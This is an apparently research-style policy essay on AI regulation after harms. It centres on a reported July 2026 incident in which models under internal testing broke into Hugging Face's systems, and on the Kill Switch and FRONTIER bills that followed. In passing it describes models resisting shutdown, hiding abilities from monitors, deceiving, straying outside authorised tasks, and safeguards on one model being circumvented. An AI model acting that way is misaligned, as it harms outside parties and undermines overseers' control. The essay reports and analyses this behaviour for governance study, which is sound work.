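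However, the June negotiations don't fit this pattern, because the White House was prepared to override state child safety laws. Nor has anyone managed to shield development from regulation in practice. Hochul signed New York's frontier law in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois followed a month after the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared. The draft would replace state duties on developers with federal ones of similar weight, so developers would still be regulated.

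The first reading therefore explains the outcomes better, while the second describes what the framework would have done. The two readings may apply to different stages. Once the moratorium had failed, anyone who still wanted preemption had good reason to exempt child safety, since that might separate the parents' groups from the people worried about frontier models. No internal document shows that officials planned this, and Congress has not yet voted on a bill that would test whether the exemption divides the two groups. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from their draft (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By then, events inside the laboratories had given Congress a different reason to look at developers.

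## July 2026: models break out of tests and Congress turns to developers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later acknowledged similar incidents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets, had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An age limit or a crisis-line rule could not have prevented this harm, because it came from a company's own tests rather than a product on sale. The incident therefore gives some idea of how governments respond to harm caused during AI development.

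Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both of which would bind developers. As of 5 December 2026, Congress has enacted neither bill, and no state or European legislature appears to have passed a law in response to the incident.

### What was ready before the incident

Both bills were largely written before OpenAI's disclosure, since two days is too little time to write one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a print date of 13 July, before the breach was public. The FRONTIER Act came from the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published seven weeks earlier.

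The US government had already restricted access to two leading models because of a feared harm. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later in June. They did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

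Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsored the Kill Switch Act, used the June episode to argue for his bill. Lieu wrote that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" because no law set out when or how to act in an AI emergency.

The FRONTIER Act shortens the June draft's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, blocks fewer state laws, and gives the Commerce Department an emergency power that seems to be new. The bill's print date is 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors could have changed a deadline at the last minute. They are unlikely to have written the emergency power that quickly, since it runs to about seventeen pages, with rules on hearings, appeals and expiry dates. The changes more likely came from criticism of the draft. Soon after the June controls, the legal think tank LawAI had called for narrower preemption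 of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the new bill contains both.

The incident gave the sponsors a real event to point to. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's breakout when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. The bills are still best described as precautionary, because the incident did not create them, though it may have brought their introduction forward by days or weeks.

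### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill, which he introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency and could revise the definitions every year.

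Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days. Such incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, ranging from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

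The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that ignored a shutdown order for a month could owe $600 million.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that its sponsors cited. It covers only events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal evaluation. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that a company has not yet offered to anyone. An exemption for tests is generally sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and the drafters had no reason in early July to expect a test to harm anyone outside the company.

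The bill lists powers over models in operation and users' access to them, so a company could obey a shutdown order and continue to train its next model. On the four-grade scale, the bill would be a light condition on training, since a developer would need a working off switch to sell the trained model.

### Who would owe what under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The duties it imposes increase with the company's size.

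| Tier | Test, over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the compute threshold | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
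| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The second tier's revenue threshold averages only about $17 million a year, so a company that spends heavily on training would reach that long before its sales were large. The compute threshold is less well designed because officials could raise it but not lower it, so capable models could fall below it as algorithms improve.

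The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule fits the July incident better than the Kill Switch Act does. A developer would have to report a "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt, and the bill makes no general exception for tests. OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, provided that at least one of the models was above the threshold, though this is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the state probably could not have demanded a report on the July breach.

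The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, as under the Illinois law. For very large developers, the licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the organisation's judgement. The organisation could recommend changes, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The bill sets no specific penalty for refusing a recommendation, but companies that broke the reporting or audit rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

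### An exception for minors

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would therefore displace most of what California, New York and Illinois require in their frontier laws. The bill as introduced sets no end date, whereas the June draft's freeze on state laws would have ended after three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still gave the three-year figure in September.

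States could still enforce general laws, control their own purchases of AI and regulate companies that deploy models. They could also pass laws that specifically protect minors from harms from AI use, including rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. California's SB 243 and New York's ban on flattering minors would survive. California's September 2026 law on risks to children, which the June draft might have blocked, probably would too.

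The bill lets states regulate deployment only if their laws impose no duties on developers concerning training, but it attaches no such condition to laws that protect minors. A state could apparently forbid developers to train chatbots on children's personal data, as an early version of California's AB 1064 would have done. If Congress passed the bill, child safety could become one of the few grounds on which a state could still audit a developer or demand disclosures about its training.

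The bill's preemption list covers disclosures, audits, reports and approvals, but not safety standards as such. Read literally, the bill would also displace California's duty to publish a safety framework but might still allow a stricter state law, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since they promised developers a uniform national standard, and a court might read the list more broadly.

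### The power to suspend training

Section 8 goes further than any current American law. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before completing a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Both kinds of order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape an order by fine-tuning. Violating an order could cost $10 million a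 day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

A provisional order followed by one final order could stop a training run for 135 days. At the pace METR measured in November, the longest tasks that leading models can complete would more than double in length in that time. The delay would be a serious loss for a single developer, but its competitors could continue.

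On the four-grade scale, an order that suspended development would be a limit on training. But each order would apply only to one developer and the models it named, so the secretary could not use it to cap training across the industry. Section 8 probably would not have applied to the July breach, because nothing made public about it suggests a danger of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A breach like that could still force a company to file a report.

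Section 8 would also reduce the government's power by becoming the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did in June. This may appeal to developers, who would gain deadlines and a right to a hearing.

### Congress from September to December

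The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. The legislative tracker LegiScan showed no further action by early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and there is no sign of a committee vote on either bill since. On 6 August, Lieu said that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the session ends in early January.

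McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but unlikely to do so quickly. But President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would give up America's lead over China, although neither July bill proposed a moratorium. Roll Call concluded that no bill had a critical mass of support.

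In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley, the sponsor of the ban on AI companions for minors, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that included loss of control. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

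Advocacy groups wanted more than the July bills contained. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts justified binding safety standards set by the government. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies both signed. After the chatbot deaths, groups concerned with children had mostly asked for rules on products, but here they asked for standards on frontier models.

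In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a rival House plan, an outline for what Jacobs's office called sweeping legislation (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The plan is at an even earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act. The day before the outline's release, California had published recommendations for mandatory safety standards set by the state, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three current proposals for emergency powers in California and Congress, none of them law, and warned that they did not make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown.

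### Regulators with existing powers

The strongest official actions so far have come from agencies acting under existing law. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it had begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

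These demands are binding, unlike the letters that members of Congress sent after Grok praised Hitler. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would probably have to show that the companies misled or injured consumers, and a break-in at another company does not obviously fit that description. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. If it led to design changes, a consumer protection agency would have influenced development without any law specific to frontier AI.

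According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on the 4th that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August, but the AI Act exempts models used only for research and development before release. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority.

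The scope of the act's duty to report serious incidents is also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason. Europe had a precautionary law in force before July, but lawmakers had written it mainly for models on the market.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Those four subjects do not include a cap on training, and no government has signed the compact. Burnham indicated that a British AI bill should wait until the international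 principles were settled.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In the autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed that explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

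No law required OpenAI to withhold the model. SB 53 sets no standard for alignment, and OpenAI could have amended its own safety framework. Neither July bill would have required OpenAI to withhold the model unless it had presented an imminent catastrophe.

The July incident may have influenced the decision. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding stronger protections around future training and evaluations, and releasing a model in October that strayed outside its authorised tasks would have been embarrassing. It later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But a company might also hold back an unreliable model for commercial reasons. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost a product launch and perhaps a month or two of sales, but the decision did not stop it from developing a replacement.

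## Why regulation after a harm usually targets deployment

The Hugging Face break-in was unusual because it happened while a developer was still testing its models. Almost every earlier harm came from a product already in use, and governments mostly responded by regulating products. This pattern has at least six possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. For example, a disaster during training could lead to limits on training if governments regulate wherever a harm arises, but would not if they avoid regulating development whatever happens.

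The table applies the five questions to twelve cases. The last column answers the fifth question with a grade on the four-grade scale.

| Response | Trigger | Whom it binds | Act it regulates | Before or after release | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT order, 2023 | Data leak | OpenAI, as developer and operator | Use of personal data, including for training | After | Conditions (light) |
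| Irish actions on Meta and X, 2024 | Use of people's posts; no reported injury | Developers | Training on Europeans' posts | Before (Meta), after (X) | Conditions |
| Lawsuits over chatbot deaths, from 2024 | Deaths | Operators and developers | Unsafe design, poor warnings | Mostly after | Indirect at most |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Fake nudes of students | Users and platforms | Publishing an image or failing to remove it | After | None |
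| California's SB 243, 2025 | A teenager's death | Operators | Treatment of minors and users in distress | After | Indirect at most |
| AB 1064, early draft, 2025 | Deaths | Developers | Designing companions for children; training on their data | Before | Conditions |
| GUARD Act, not enacted | Deaths | Operators | Admitting minors to AI companions | After | Indirect at most |
| Asian blocks on Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images | xAI, as operator | Offering the service | After | None |
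| New York's ban on flattering minors, from 2027 | Harm to minors | Operators | Twelve chatbot features | After | Indirect |
| EU ban on undressing tools, 2026 | Sexualised images | Providers | Offering a tool without safeguards | Before and after | Conditions (light) |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Feared catastrophe | Developers | Publishing safety plans and reports | Before and after | Conditions (light) |
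| FRONTIER Act, not enacted | Feared catastrophe, then the July breach | Developers | Reporting, audits, emergency suspension | Before and after | Conditions; limits in an emergency |

Nine of the twelve responses followed a reported harm, and six of those nine were graded "none" or "indirect". The other three set conditions on training, though legislators deleted the one in AB 1064 before passing the bill. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

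Bills in Congress show a similar pattern. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included about a dozen bills on chatbots but only three that would put duties on frontier developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only measure it listed as enacted.

### How shocks change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that develop largely independently: problems competing for officials' attention, solutions that experts and advocates have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood. Policy change becomes likely when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people who have spent years promoting a solution hurry to attach it to the current problem.

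A "focusing event" can create an opportunity for policy change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon's definition, which includes a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", and a policymaker's personal experience. New York's vetoed bill on inaccurate AI answers is an example of a response to personal experience, since Meta's chatbot had invented allegations against several legislators.

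In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland defines focusing events more narrowly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm affects a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

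The Grok images fit this definition well. The suicides fit it less well, because Sewell Setzer's mother sued eight months after he died and other cases emerged one by one. But DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events rarely open a policy window, and that governments act after they or neighbouring governments have accumulated experience of a problem. The chatbot laws fit that finding. New York passed the first one more than two years after the Belgian newspaper report about Eliza, and eleven other states followed within sixteen months.

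The theory also suggests that legislators will use whatever solution is ready when a window opens. The DEFIANCE Act, introduced in 2025, would let victims sue people who knowingly produce or distribute sexual forgeries of them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but as of August Steptoe had recorded no House vote.

Kingdon's framework is popular, but *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) acknowledges complaints that studies using it often fail to define and measure its concepts consistently. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper (Birkland, 2019), concedes that researchers can judge an event's influence only afterwards. The theory helps explain why governments act at all, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will regulate products or training.

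### Remedies that fit the harm

The simplest explanation is that legislators regulate the stage where a harm arose because a rule there can prevent it. For example, removing a fake nude, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires, helps the student it depicts, whereas a cap on frontier training would not have stopped the classmates who made it. On this view, a harm that arose during training would lead to rules on training.

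Italy's order against ChatGPT doesn't fit the pattern of targeting deployment, because a leak from the product led the Garante to object to training. The early draft of AB 1064 also fits poorly. Its supporters cited deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, but the draft restricted training on children's data, which is mainly a privacy matter.

### Victims people can see

Another explanation is that the public and legislators can see the people a product hurts. Parents can describe a child's last conversation to a committee, while a training run by itself rarely has an obvious victim. Birkland notes that the news media reliably highlight dramatic events with vivid images and sympathetic victims. Grok's two scandals support this explanation. Its sexualised images, which had identifiable victims, drew a much stronger response than its praise for Hitler.

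Training itself can harm writers and artists, but many don't know that a developer used their work. The TRAIN Act, a bill on Steptoe's list, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out. The apparent need for such a bill suggests that harm from training is hard to see.

SB 53 bound developers even though its findings cited no injury, so the visibility of victims can't explain it. Newsom signed it two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064, which had more visible victims. Sympathetic victims seem to help get an issue onto the agenda, but they don't determine whether a governor will sign a bill.

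### Laws that already apply

Officials can act fastest with powers they already have, and most of those powers concern products. The families sued under product liability and negligence law, and the FTC used its consumer protection powers. If this explanation is right, responses should reach training wherever existing law covers it, as happened in Italy and Ireland under the GDPR. Of the six explanations, this one best accounts for those two cases.

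Advocates also describe chatbots in terms that fit existing law. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text written with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. It is meant to complement laws on product liability, negligence, privacy and deceptive practices. But treating chatbots as products can also lead to restrictions on training. A House bill of almost the same name would ban training chatbots on minors' chat logs, and on adults' logs without their consent.

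Existing law doesn't explain why legislators wrote so many new statutes. The EU already had the Digital Services Act when it banned undressing tools, and twelve states passed chatbot laws even though families could already sue.

### Ready texts

New statutes often borrow from older ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty resembles copyright law's system for removing pirated material. The pending NO FAKES Act resembles that system even more closely because it includes counter-notices and penalties for false claims. Rules on age checks and addictive rewards come from debates about social media. These templates deal with what users see and share, since the older laws had no training runs to regulate. Companies reinforced this pattern by supporting similar chatbot bills in several states.

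Legislators who wanted to regulate training also had a text to copy, because SB 1047 had been public since 2024. Sponsors in Illinois and Utah combined duties for frontier developers with child protection, but neither proposal became law. The availability of a text therefore can't explain why legislators chose product rules over rules for developers. The EU's ban on undressing tools is also hard to explain this way, because the EU could have just required the removal of images but instead regulated the companies that supply the tools.

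### Company influence and Google's two tiers

If companies steer legislators away from regulating development, bills should lose their training rules during lobbying. AB 1064 lost its training rules, but technology companies kept fighting the bill after it covered only products. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported Illinois's SB 315, which binds developers. New York's second chatbot law is the hardest case for this explanation, because its supporters stressed that the industry hadn't written it, yet it too mainly regulates what a chatbot does with minors.

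A June 2026 proposal from Google shows how a company might keep the two subjects separate. It would create a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, for the most advanced models. Industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board.

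At first, FARO could cover developers whose models used more than 10^26 operations. Coverage would later depend instead on whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would have to declare that it had followed its published safety framework and appropriate testing standards. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, but their reports would be confidential. FARO would also set standards for building and testing models, so the proposal would place a condition on training.

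For less capable systems, including everyday chatbots, Google would rely on existing law, amended where necessary. It wants some new duties, such as limits on emotional dependency, but says regulation should address "outputs, not inputs". It considers training on public web pages fair use under copyright law, so an illustrator could complain that a generated picture copied her work but not that a developer had trained on it. Website owners could opt out through a machine-readable tag.

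In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that this division lets Google influence what counts as an AI problem. Most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but some harms have none of these. For instance, a local newspaper might lose readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no single summary clearly copies an article. Gondwe adds that small publishers may not know they need to opt out.

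Gondwe also worries about FARO's independence, especially because Google wants FARO's board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe recommends a majority of public-interest directors, funding required by law, and public summaries of audits.

The division suits Google. The company faces lawsuits over deaths linked to Gemini, and a rule about outputs gives a court less reason to examine how it trained the model. But Google did not invent it. California had passed separate laws on frontier models and chatbots the year before, with different sponsors. Google also accepts that privacy rules should protect users' data during development, so part of Italy's objection to ChatGPT would still apply. The criticism is most persuasive about people whose public work is used in training, because their complaint concerns an input and does not involve a threat to national security.

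### The value of AI leadership

Governments may also avoid regulating development because they want to lead in AI. Newsom cited California's lead when he vetoed SB 1047, and House Speaker Mike Johnson cited America's when he opposed a moratorium.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formal reason why such competition could survive a limited disaster, or "warning shot". In its model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to race. Suppose the winner gains 60, the loser gains nothing, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. A competitor then ends up with -40 by winning and -100 by losing, a difference of 60. If a warning shot convinces both that they would lose 200 in a disaster, the figures become -140 and -200, and the difference is still 60. The exception in the model is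 a warning shot severe enough that governments impose liability, which would change the payoffs.

A simple reason to target deployment is that a government can block a website within its borders but cannot stop a data centre in another country. When Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted against Grok, they blocked posts or the service and did not try to stop xAI's training. They had little AI leadership to lose, which suggests that protecting it is not the main reason governments spare training.

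American politicians also disagree about how much leadership in AI matters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Steptoe lists among pending bills. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. Because this would restrict the growth of computing for training, the bill falls in the highest of the four grades. Its stated reasons are safety, jobs and energy costs rather than a single injury. By August, it had not advanced since its introduction.

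Most cases probably need more than one of these explanations. Existing law best explains the first official responses, including those in Italy and Ireland. The fit between harm and remedy and the availability of ready texts better explain the later statutes. Company pressure seems to have mattered most in deciding which strict provisions survived.

### The missing comparison

Nearly all the harms of 2023 to 2025 arose in deployment. Such harms should lead to product rules whether governments regulate wherever harm arises or avoid regulating development whatever happens, so adding more chatbot laws to the table would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

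These cases do little to distinguish the "regulate where harm arises" hypothesis from the "avoid development" hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm in deployment has a 90% chance of leading to a product rule under the first hypothesis and a 95% chance under the second. A forecaster who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the first a 37% chance after ten product rules. The actual evidence is even weaker because states copied one another, so their laws are not independent cases.

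By contrast, a single harm in development that led to an enacted rule on development would be strong evidence for "regulate where harm arises" over "avoid development". If the chance of such a rule were 90% under the first and 5% under the second, the same forecaster's confidence in the first would rise from 50% to 95%.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) says that high-profile AI incidents drove several policy changes. It mentions three cases, all concerning the use of AI rather than its training: opposition to an algorithm in British visa decisions, a law on AI in job interviews, and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves.

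The way people count incidents may exaggerate the imbalance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the definition of an incident affects what gets reported and investigated. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, but recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm. A model that escaped a test but injured no one might appear in the database without triggering a legal duty to report. Developers can also keep such events private more easily than they can hide a chatbot's public posts.

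### How far July 2026 helps

The July break-ins come closest to the missing comparison because they arose during development. Congress did turn to developers, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a training run. But legislators can easily introduce a bill, so a bill is much weaker evidence than a law. If such a bill were 95% likely under the "regulate where harm arises" hypothesis and 60% likely under "avoid development", seeing it would raise the forecaster's probability for the first hypothesis only from 50% to 61%.

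Even that may be too much, since both main bills were largely written before OpenAI's disclosure. A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report certain dangerous activity within seven days. Judging by its lower bill number, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it before he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Some of the responses targeted deployment rather than development. The Kill Switch Act mainly governs systems in operation. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, probably introduced the same week judging by its bill number, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. According to Steptoe's summary, it does not mention agreements to delay training.

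The July case differed from the earlier ones in more than where the harm arose. The known victims were companies, there were no reported deaths, and drafts of frontier legislation were ready. If Congress never passes a law in response, that could be because governments avoid regulating development or because a hacked company attracts less sympathy than a bereaved family. A development accident that injured people would be a better test of whether governments avoid regulating development.

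It is also too early to judge. Birkland usually looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which here would run until July 2028. Birkland also describes how opponents try to slow the debate until alarm fades and people notice what a remedy would cost. Sponsors can reintroduce any bills that lapse in January.

### From isolated deaths to mass casualties

The chatbot deaths happened one at a time, and their causes are disputed. An event that killed thousands of people at once might produce a different kind of response, not just a stronger one. DeLeo and colleagues say in their study of disasters that severe events can lead to policy change, and that sudden events are also more influential. The September 11 attacks led to major changes in aviation security around the world.

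The number of deaths alone, however, is a poor guide to whether a disaster will change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Covid-19 had killed more than two million people and dominated politics when DeLeo and colleagues wrote in 2021, but they found that it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. They also note that school shootings often bring attention without new laws, because opposing groups use the attention to promote rival explanations.

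*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes the pandemic as a focusing event surrounded by misinformation and political polarisation. A mass-casualty AI event could be just as divisive. Countries may also disagree about what such an event means. According to Birkland, the Fukushima nuclear accident reopened debates about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, but countries drew different conclusions from it.

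Even if a disaster arose in deployment, how it happened would affect whether product rules still seemed adequate. If someone used a hosted chatbot to help make a pathogen, the operator could close accounts and add filters, and politicians might accept that. If the person used published weights, nobody could recall the model, so product rules alone would be much harder to defend, and governments would have more reason to control the training or release of the next model.

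Researchers have not settled what makes such a response effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the question among those that need historical case studies. It also includes the question of whether researchers could stage controlled demonstrations that would serve as convincing warnings. The agenda-setting research suggests looking at which proposals are ready before a harm occurs. Congress had no draft bill with a power to suspend training when Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, but after a disaster in 2027 it would already have one in the FRONTIER Act.
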